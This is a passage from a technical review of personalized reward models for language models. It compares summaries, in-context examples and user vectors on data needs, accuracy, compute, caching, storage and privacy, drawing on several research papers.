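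The history is less useful if some comparisons do not separate the types. Suppose that on half the pairs in the history, both types choose by coin toss. A predictor that recognizes these pairs can ignore them. One that doesn't will count the coin tosses as evidence, so each choice it counts points to the right type only 65% of the time. The table gives the expected accuracy, in percent, on target pairs that do separate the types:

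| Comparisons in the history | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate the types | 68.0 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Half do, and the predictor knows which | 59.0 | 66.5 | 70.4 | 74.7 |
| Half do, but the predictor counts them all | 59.0 | 63.1 | 65.9 | 69.7 |

The predictor that counts every choice is less accurate after nine comparisons than the other predictor is after five. A summarizer or encoder can learn from other users which comparisons matter. A reward model trained on raw comparisons could learn this too, so compression isn't required.

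If half the target pairs also don't distinguish between the types, the average benefit of personalization halves again. If no comparison in a history distinguishes between two explanations, as in Mara's case, more comparisons of the same kind don't help to choose between them.

### Errors that a longer history can't fix

The 80% ceiling comes from the users' inconsistency. A reward model's accuracy may level off well below such a ceiling because the model misjudges responses even when it has an accurate description of the user. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) separate this error from the error of inferring the wrong description. They use "context" to mean the missing information behind a preference, which can be a user profile or an instruction such as "Be scientific".

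Let Δ be the true difference in score between two responses for a user whose context is c. The model estimates this difference as Δ̂(c) when it receives the true context, and as Δ̂(ĉ) when it receives an inferred context ĉ. Then

|Δ − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

Suppose Mara's true lead for a short answer is 2. The model predicts a lead of 1.5 from an accurate description of her and 0.5 from a description inferred from four comparisons. The second prediction is off by 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging the responses and 1.0 from the inaccurate description. More comparisons can reduce only the error from the description.

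The first part can be large. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 examples in which the preferred response depends entirely on the context. In one example, an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza should cover nutritional facts and history in one context and the effect on the food industry in the other. An ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters chose correctly in 51.0% of cases without the context and 86.7% with it. Training on such examples raised accuracy with the context to 98.5%. The model had the correct context both before and after this training, so the gain of about 12 points came entirely from using it better.

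More specific context makes preferences easier to predict, but it is also harder to infer. In the extreme case, the context could be "The preferred response is the first one", which would leave the reward model nothing to judge, but inferring that sentence is as hard as the original task. In tests by Pitis and colleagues, predictions were best with criteria written for one prompt, worse with a description of the situation, and worst with a single profile for all of a user's prompts. A written summary of Mara is this last kind of context, since the same text has to serve for questions about rice and wedding toasts.

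Pitis and colleagues found that such a profile can be inferred well from as few as 16 to 32 choices. The median Chatbot Arena user made only 7, and the median PRISM user's 22 are far from independent of one another.

### Longer histories in the prompt

Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe on Chatbot Arena with a 70-billion-parameter judge, varying the user's history from 2 to 15 comparisons. Each additional comparison raised accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. With five, the judge was more accurate than it was with no information about the user. This implies that a shorter history did not help and may have reduced accuracy, which is plausible because SynthesizeMe has hardly anything to check its prompt against when it has only two comparisons.

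A steady gain of 0.8 points per added comparison would total about 10 points between 2 and 15 comparisons, without the flattening seen in the two-type example. But the group of users changes along the curve, because for each length N, Ryan and colleagues kept only people with at least N available comparisons and drew N of each person's comparisons at random. SynthesizeMe reserves 30% of a person's comparisons as target pairs, so someone needs about 22 in total to be included at N = 15. People with that many comparisons may be easier to predict than others. Following the same people from 2 to 15 comparisons would separate the effect of adding comparisons from the effect of changing the group.

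This test used Chatbot Arena because 15 comparisons there may cover 15 different subjects, whereas PRISM participants often made several about the same one. The result can't be attributed to the persona or the examples alone, since a full SynthesizeMe prompt contains both. It is also weak evidence about the long histories that a commercial service could collect, because most users in the benchmark had fewer than 25 comparisons.

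A text by the user contains much more evidence than a choice between two responses, so one may be nearly enough. In their tests of PersRM-R1, which matches responses to a person's writing style, Li and colleagues compared one sample text with three. The accuracies below are in percent:

| Model | News, 1 text | News, 3 texts | New genres, 1 text | New genres, 3 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, untrained for this task | 77.6 | 78.3 | 72.4 | 76.2 |
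| Llama 70B, untrained for this task | 94.3 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 93.9 |
| PersRM-R1 7B | 93.8 | 94.1 | 92.3 | 92.6 |

The new genres are blogs, interviews and chats, which were absent from the training data. Only the weakest model gained much from the extra texts. A gain of 0.3 points on the 439 pairs in the new genres is about one more correct prediction, and those pairs come from only three authors. Li and colleagues trained PersRM-R1 with a single text per input, so it's useful to know that adding two more did no harm. But a developer can't use these results to decide how many of Mara's choices to collect.

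### Some user vectors stop improving

With PReF, each new answer from the user changes the weights on the shared base functions. Shenfeld and colleagues compared it with VPL and PAL on 84 simulated users, each with two preferences drawn from seven attributes, such as a liking for either long or concise answers:

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77 | 83 | 85 |
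| VPL | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| PAL | 56 | 59 | 61 |

The 95% intervals are about two points either way. The paper gives two inconsistent definitions of these percentages. In the table's caption they are win rates against the original language model's responses, but in the text they are AUC-ROC, a measure of how well the scores separate preferred from rejected responses. Neither is pairwise accuracy, so the percentages aren't comparable with those in the two-type example. Whichever measure was used, PReF and VPL were about equal after five answers, but VPL stopped improving after ten.

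Bose and colleagues found something similar when they gave LoRe, VPL and PAL more comparisons from new users. LoRe's accuracy rose steadily on all three of their datasets, but VPL's and PAL's barely changed. Bose and colleagues report that the two methods' representations of the user hardly changed either, and point out that VPL's encoder computes a new user's vector but can't relearn it. LoRe and PReF fit new weights to the user's choices, so contradictory evidence changes those weights directly.

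This advantage disappeared in a later test of the same methods on PRISM, reported in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. These are the accuracies for new users, in percent:

| | Bose and colleagues | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Average comparisons per new user | 3.9 | 9.6 |
| Unpersonalized baseline | 61.0 | 60.2 |
| VPL | 58.2 | 58.8 |
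| PAL | 59.0 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 59.7 |

The other three results differ by less than two points, while LoRe's is 11 points lower despite the longer histories. The underlying models may partly explain this gap. Bose and colleagues used fixed embeddings from an existing reward model, while the later test used a fine-tuned general language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Size alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since enlarging that model to 8 billion parameters improved the accuracy of VRF, the paper's own method, by only about half a point for new users. Differences in how the teams selected their PRISM pairs may also have contributed.

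In the same paper, PReF was less accurate for new users than an unpersonalized baseline. On the most varied version of PersonalLLM, it reached 81.1% for new users with nine comparisons each, while the baseline reached 90.5%. For known users, who supplied 45 comparisons each, PReF reached 94.4%. Nine recorded comparisons were apparently too few to fit a new user's weights reliably, although Shenfeld and colleagues report that PReF beats an unpersonalized model after five answers. PReF is designed to select the questions each user answers, which may explain part of the difference.

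VRF had the highest accuracy on PRISM at every history length tested, from one comparison to nine. Its lead over PAL, the next-best method, was largest with a single comparison, at 1.9 points. This fits the idea that knowledge from other users helps most when the new user's history is short.

The number of base functions also affects how many comparisons a new user needs, because each function adds a weight to estimate. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from more than six base functions. VRF did best with eight on PersonalLLM and the Reddit summaries, and with twelve on PRISM.

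Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices to set their weights, then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a version personalized for them. The volunteers preferred the personalized version 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is a rare case of real people judging the final answers. But the test didn't include a third answer based on another volunteer's weights, so we can't tell how much of the preference was due to personalization and how much to a generally appealing style.

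### Choosing the next question

A service that can ask Mara questions doesn't have to wait for useful comparisons. PReF looks for the pair of responses about which its estimate of her weights leaves the most uncertainty. It starts from a matrix that records what the earlier choices have revealed:

M = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + βI

For each earlier comparison, d is the difference between the two responses on the base functions, and p is the predicted probability of the user's choice. β is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and I is the identity matrix. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so a choice the model could already predict confidently adds little.

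The uncertainty about a possible new pair with difference d is proportional to

√(dᵀ M⁻¹ d)

In Mara's original four comparisons, the responses differed by one unit in both brevity and sourcing. With β at 0.5, the fitted weights give her usual choice a probability of 70%, and the uncertainty about three possible questions is:

| Possible question | Difference (brevity, sourcing) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
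| Short and sourced, or long and unsourced | (1, 1) | 0.96 |
| Short or long, both sourced | (1, 0) | 1.11 |
| Short and unsourced, or long and sourced | (1, −1) | 2.00 |

PReF would select the third question, which distinguishes between the two explanations of her choices. After she answers, it updates the weights and the matrix, then selects another question about whatever is most uncertain.

The program finds the direction of greatest uncertainty directly from M, then has a language model generate two responses on opposite sides of it, which removes the need for a list of ready-made pairs. In a test by Shenfeld and colleagues, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

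This saving depends on base functions that capture the relevant tastes. If no function measures sourcing, PReF can't choose questions to test for a preference about sources. The method also can't shorten existing histories, like those in PRISM and Chatbot Arena. In principle, a language model could choose questions for a written summary too, by finding a pair for which two plausible descriptions of Mara lead to different predictions.

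### The comparisons other people supply first

The other data budget consists of the comparisons that a method needs from other people before its first prediction for Mara. These are the numbers behind some of the results:

| Method and test | From other people | From each new user |
|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe with a frozen judge | None to train the judge; some to optimize the persona instruction | 2 to 15 comparisons |
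| PLUS on PRISM | 20,000 training examples | 3 comparisons |
| FSPO | About 994,000 synthetic examples, including development data | 4 or 8 comparisons |
| LoRe on PRISM | About 2,500 comparisons | About 4 comparisons |
| VRF on PRISM | About 5,700 comparisons | About 10 comparisons |
| PReF on PRISM | Part of a set of about 150,000 simulated judgments | 5 or 10 comparisons |
| PersRM-R1 | About 17,200 pairs built from 63 authors' writing | 1 or 3 texts |

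These are the amounts researchers used, not the minimum each method requires. LoRe's small figure also excludes the comparisons used to train the existing reward model that LoRe started from.

PRISM lacks the overlap between people's judgments that PReF needs, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate about 50 people's judgments for each prompt. They then compared PReF with instructions that PRISM participants had written to tell a chatbot what they wanted. Answers based on those instructions won 61.9% of comparisons with unpersonalized answers, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five choices and 80.2% after ten. This is weaker evidence for a vector over text than the gap suggests, because a language model judged the answers. PReF could learn that judge's simulated preferences from examples, while the participants had described their own preferences.

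More data from other people can also reduce the need for personalization. Bose and colleagues raised the number of Reddit comparisons from each of 20 training users from 100 to 150. The unpersonalized baseline's accuracy for new people rose from 60.0% to 64.3%, while LoRe's rose only from 66.2% to 66.7%, so LoRe's lead shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4. In the later test that included VRF, the same increase raised the baseline's accuracy by 1.4 points and did not improve LoRe's. A developer who can collect another thousand comparisons may gain more by improving the shared model than by refining how it represents each user.

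None of these papers tests summaries, raw examples and vectors at different history lengths under one protocol. VRF's curves cover only vector methods, and SynthesizeMe's cover a combination of summary and examples. A direct comparison would test all three forms on the same users and target pairs, with the same underlying model, adding each person's comparisons one at a time. If compression helps mainly by bringing in knowledge from other users, summaries and vectors should be more accurate at first, and raw examples should catch up as the history grows.

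## Costs of computing, storing and updating each form

A service that personalizes a reward model does four kinds of computation. It trains the parts that all users share, usually once. It sets up each user, for example by writing a summary. It scores responses, perhaps thousands of times per user, and it updates the user's record after a new choice. Raw comparisons need no computation to set up, but they add more to every later score than summaries and vectors, which do need setup. The form that takes the least computation overall therefore depends on how many responses the service scores for each person.

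### One user with ten comparisons

Suppose Mara has now made ten comparisons, each with a prompt of 50 tokens and two responses of 300 tokens. (Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes.) Her history is then 6,500 tokens long, or roughly 4,900 words. Her summary has 100 tokens, and her vector has 512 numbers, like those in Nam and colleagues' tests of VPL. The table counts the tokens that language models have to process. It assumes that all the models are the same size and that a token costs as much to read as to write:

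| Cost | Written summary | In-context examples | User vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training shared parts | None with a frozen judge; PLUS trains a summarizer and a reward model | None with a frozen judge; otherwise a reward model trained on long inputs | Always needed: an encoder or base functions |
| Setting up Mara | 6,600 in a single pass; 130,000 or more with a search | 0 | About 7,000, plus a small network or regression |
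| Scoring one response | 450 | 6,850 | 350 |
| Updating after a new choice | 850 to revise the old summary; 7,250 to write a new one | 0, but each later score costs 650 more | About 700 |

The setup figure for the vector comes from embedding 20 responses, each with its prompt. An update needs only the two new embeddings if the service has stored the old ones.

Scoring with the raw history takes about 15 times as many tokens as scoring with the summary. Using the vector instead of the summary saves only another 100 tokens per response, so most of the reduction comes from replacing the raw history with either one.

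The summary takes the least storage, at about 400 bytes. The vector takes about 2 KB at four bytes per number, and the raw text takes about 26 KB. For a million users, even the raw text takes only 26 GB.

The update row doesn't show how the choice of update method affects the summary's quality. Revising the old summary takes little compute, but it can't recover details the old summary left out, and it carries over the old errors. Writing a new summary from all eleven comparisons avoids both problems. A service could also wait until Mara has made several new choices before updating, but her summary would be out of date in the meantime.

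### How soon a summary pays for itself

If C is the cost of making a summary, H the length of the history and S the length of the summary, the summary has repaid its cost after

n = C / (H − S)

scored responses. A summary written in a single pass costs 6,500 tokens to read the history and 100 to write, so n = 6,600 / 6,400, or just over 1. It pays for itself with the second response, which means within one target pair. The length of the history hardly matters, because a longer history raises the cost and the saving together.

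The summarizer's size affects how soon a summary saves compute. When PLUS pairs its 3-billion-parameter summarizer with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, each summarizer token takes about six times as much compute as a reward-model token, and the reward model must score seven responses before the summary has saved as much compute as it took to produce.

SynthesizeMe's search for reasoning that predicts the user's choices takes far more computation. Ryan and colleagues don't report the number of calls to the language model, but their settings imply about 200 for ten comparisons. Each of the 20 trials makes up to seven calls for the building comparisons and three for the checking ones. At 650 tokens per call, the search processes 130,000 tokens. Using a 100-token summary instead of the ten comparisons saves that many tokens after about 20 scored responses. If the search made 300 such calls,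 saving as many tokens as it used would take about 30 responses.

These estimates are low because the prompt for a checking call also contains the comparisons that survived the filter. If three of seven survive, the search processes about 247,000 tokens and must be followed by 39 scored responses to save as many tokens as it used. The full method then keeps the surviving comparisons in the judge's input, so it saves less on each response, and the number rises to 56. A service that generates 64 candidate responses and picks the best would pass that number with a single prompt, but someone who asks for one comparison a month would need more than two years. Ryan and colleagues found that more trials improved accuracy but took longer, and settled on ten per round.

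### Storing the processed history

These calculations assume that the model reads Mara's history again for every response, which it doesn't have to do. For every token, each layer of a language model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, and uses them again when it processes later tokens. If the history always comes first in the input, a service can store these lists and reuse them for each new response, which is called caching.

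Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers per token. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, one token takes

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

The cache for Mara's 6,500 tokens therefore takes about 0.85 GB, over 400,000 times as much as her vector. A processor with 80 GB of memory could hold the model's weights, which take about 16 GB, and the caches of about 75 users like her. Caches for a million such users would take 850 terabytes.

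In return, caching removes most of the extra computation. Here are the tokens a model processes to score 64 candidate responses to one prompt:

| Input | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Raw history, read again for each response | 438,400 |
| Raw history, read once and cached | 28,900 |
| Existing summary, read again for each response | 28,800 |
| Existing summary, read once and cached | 22,500 |

Using the cached history takes almost the same amount of computation as using an uncached summary. The table slightly understates the computation for the cached history, because each new token still uses the keys and values of all 6,500 earlier tokens. This adds roughly a fifth to the computation for each new token.

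A service can also process Mara's history when she sends a prompt, score all the candidates, and then discard the cache. The break-even formula then gives a number of prompts instead of responses. A single-pass summary breaks even at the second prompt, but the 247,000-token search takes 39 prompts, or 56 if the examples stay in the input. Caching therefore weakens the economic case for an elaborate summary much more than for a simple one.

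Caching works best when the history only grows at the end. Appending a new comparison adds 650 tokens to process, but removing Mara's first comparison invalidates the stored keys and values for all the later ones. Selecting the earlier comparisons most similar to each new prompt also removes most of the benefit, because the examples keep changing. Any change to the model's weights invalidates every stored cache.

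### What researchers have timed

P-TTT writes a user's comparisons into the reward model's weights. Wang and colleagues found that it took between 2.446 and 4.694 seconds to score a batch of 32 samples with four comparisons each, depending on the model and dataset. This was 1.70 to 1.83 times faster than putting the comparisons in the prompt and 6.21 to 9.72 times faster than fine-tuning the model for each user.

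P-TTT's speed advantage over in-context examples looks small for a method that removes the whole history from the input. The reason may be that P-TTT still has to read the history once. With Mara's token lengths, four comparisons have 2,600 tokens. An in-context model without caching reads them twice, once for each response in the target pair, and processes 5,900 tokens in total. P-TTT reads them once and processes 3,300. The ratio is 1.79, which is inside the measured range, but Wang and colleagues' texts may have other lengths, so the match could be partly luck. If the explanation is right, an in-context model with caching would also process 3,300 tokens, and most of P-TTT's speed advantage would disappear. Wang and colleagues don't mention caching for the in-context model or name the hardware.

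P-TTT would still need much less storage than cached keys and values. The smaller Qwen model has 24 layers. P-TTT updates four of them and needs a list of 4,864 numbers for each, so at 16 bits per number, one user's lists take about 39 KB. Cached keys and values for 2,600 tokens would take about 32 MB in the same model.

The comparison overstates how much computation fine-tuning would need in practice. Wang and colleagues reset the model before every sample, even when the next sample came from the same user, and ran three training steps each time. A real service could save Mara's fine-tuned weights and use them for months. It would then mainly need storage, at about 1 GB per user for a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

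Ma, Zhang and Zhao measured a much larger gap in speed between a vector-based scorer and ordinary reward models. Their scorer is a network with 2.8 million parameters that takes embeddings of the prompt, the user's profile and the response as input. On one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics processor, it scored 64 candidate responses in 0.098 milliseconds, while reward models with about 8 billion parameters took 2.38 seconds on average.

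The speed advantage of about 24,000 times leaves out the time needed to compute the embeddings, on the assumption that the chatbot has already computed them while writing the responses. Ma, Zhang and Zhao's software doesn't reuse them yet. It computes them in a separate pass that takes 0.13 seconds, which reduces the advantage to 18 times. They also note that the reward models ran on slower serving software. Embedding a user's profile took between 7 and 118 milliseconds, once per user. Scoring doesn't always take up most of the time. Generating 64 long answers took about 11 seconds, so a slow reward model would add roughly a fifth to the total.

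### Training hardware

The papers report the hardware used to train the shared parts but not the training time, so the cost in money or energy can't be calculated. Nam and colleagues trained PLUS on two to four NVIDIA H200 processors. Ryan and colleagues trained their versions of VPL on one H100 and GPO on one A6000, a cheaper processor. Their unpersonalized reward models needed one A100 at 3 billion parameters, two at 8 billion and four H200s at 70 billion. They didn't train VPL or PAL at 70 billion parameters because of hardware limits.

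Unlike the vector methods, PLUS needs its summarizer to write a new summary for every training example before the reward model can learn from it. When SynthesizeMe uses a frozen judge, its only computation shared across users is a one-time search for its persona instruction.

### When the developer changes the model

Developers replace their language models often, so a user's record may have to outlast several of them. A written summary can move to a new model unchanged, and Ryan and colleagues see this as a way to save money. A service could prepare the prompt once with a large model and then run a small judge, or prepare it with a small model and spend the savings on a better judge. In their transfer tests, prompts generally worked well between models with more than 3 billion parameters, but on Chatbot Arena the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge was very sensitive to which model had prepared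 them.

These tests used frozen judges, which can read any text. A reward model trained on one summarizer's style may do worse with another's. Using PLUS summaries with other models, as Nam and colleagues did with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, is therefore probably easier than replacing the summarizer within PLUS.

A vector works only with the reward model trained to use it. Even retraining that model and its encoder from a different random start could change what each number in the vector represents. After such a change, the service has to recompute every vector from the users' comparisons, which means processing about 7 billion tokens for a million users like Mara. A large company can afford that, but it needs the raw histories. A service that has deleted them to protect privacy can still use its summaries with the new model, but it can't recompute its vectors.

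### Reading, correcting and deleting

The forms also differ in how much control they give the user:

| | Written summary | In-context examples | User vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A few sentences | About 4,900 words for ten comparisons, with no explanation of the choices | 512 numbers without names |
| Correcting a wrong inference | Edit the sentence | Remove or relabel a choice, or add new ones | Make new choices and hope they shift the vector |
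| Deleting one choice | Write the summary again without it | Remove it from the prompt | Compute the vector again without it |
| What a leak reveals | Conclusions about the user in plain language | Everything the user asked and chose | Nothing readable, but the reward model can help to decode it |

Correcting and deleting can conflict in a written summary. If Mara edits her summary and later deletes the coffee comparison, a new summary written from the remaining nine comparisons will not include her edit unless the service stores it separately. If the service keeps the old summary instead, any sentence that came from the coffee comparison stays in use.

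Some vector methods make deletion easy. P-TTT adds up one difference for each comparison, so a service that processed Mara's comparisons independently and stored the differences could subtract the one she wants removed. With reward factorization, the service would rerun the regression on her remaining choices, which takes very little computation.

None of these steps removes a user's influence from the parts of the system that users share. If Mara's choices helped train an encoder, a summarizer or a reward model, deleting her record does not change that model's weights. A frozen judge avoids this problem, but SynthesizeMe's optimized instruction still seems to contain traits of the users it was trained on.

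Raw comparisons expose the most private information because they contain the user's own questions, which may concern an illness or a divorce. If the judge runs on another company's servers, the comparisons must also be sent with every request, whereas a summary is only 100 tokens. But a summary can state something that the user never did. A summarizer might conclude from two questions about coffee and colds that Mara worries about her health, and this sentence would be easier to misuse than the questions.

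A learned vector is less private than it looks. Anyone with both Mara's vector and the reward model can score pairs of responses to predict which ones she would prefer. With enough pairs about politics or religion, they could learn much of what they would have learned from a written summary.

Nam and colleagues warn that every method of keeping information about individual users raises privacy problems, and recommend removing sensitive details before training. They did not test how well removing them works or how it affects accuracy.

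### A readable profile that becomes a vector

A service might want both text that Mara can edit and a vector that reduces the compute needed for scoring. Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write profiles that produce good vectors in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*. In their method, BLUE, a profiler with 1 billion parameters reads a person's history of purchases or reviews and writes a profile. An embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters, which stays frozen during this training, turns the profile into a vector.

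The profiler writes several profiles of the same person, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Most of the reward depends on the vectors. It is high if the user's vector is close to that of the next item the person actually bought or reviewed, and far from those of other items. With only one other item, this part of the reward would be

log σ( (s₁ − s₂) / τ )

where s₁ is the similarity between the user's vector and the real next item, s₂ is the similarity to the other item, and τ is a scaling constant. This has the same form as the reward for a PLUS summary, with similarities in place of the reward model's scores. BLUE uses many other items and also checks the reverse direction, whether the item is closer to this user than to other users.

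A profile that is just a string of keywords could get this reward if it happened to produce a good vector. Tan and colleagues therefore add a reward for usefulness as text. The profiler picks the next item from a list using only the profile, and the reward is 1 if the pick is right and 0 if it is wrong.

BLUE's profiler was trained on Amazon purchases of clothing, shoes and jewelry, then tested on books, electronics, sports equipment and Google reviews of places in New York State. The task was to rank the user's real next item among 99 random ones. The paper reports that BLUE consistently beat strong alternatives, whether the embedding model was frozen or trained further. Its profiles also gave a language model better context than the raw history did for answering questions about a user. Those questions were about which item the user would choose next or what rating they would give, so this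 was still a form of recommendation.

Such a profile would take little computation to maintain for a reward model. If Mara changed a sentence, the service would re-embed about 100 tokens, and it could re-embed every user's profile the same way after replacing the embedding model. But her edit might not fully take effect, because one of the two vectors that BLUE uses in training combines the profile with the ten most recent interactions. If the service used that version, those interactions would still influence the vector after her edit.

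Scoring with vectors would also save less computation for a chatbot than for a shop. A shop can embed its whole catalog in advance, while a chatbot has to embed each new response before comparing it. Similarity also may not be the right measure. A profile that mentions hiking boots should have a vector close to that of a hiking boot, but the vector for "prefers brief answers" doesn't have to be close to that of a brief answer about reheating rice. Tan and colleagues did not test BLUE on choices between two responses.
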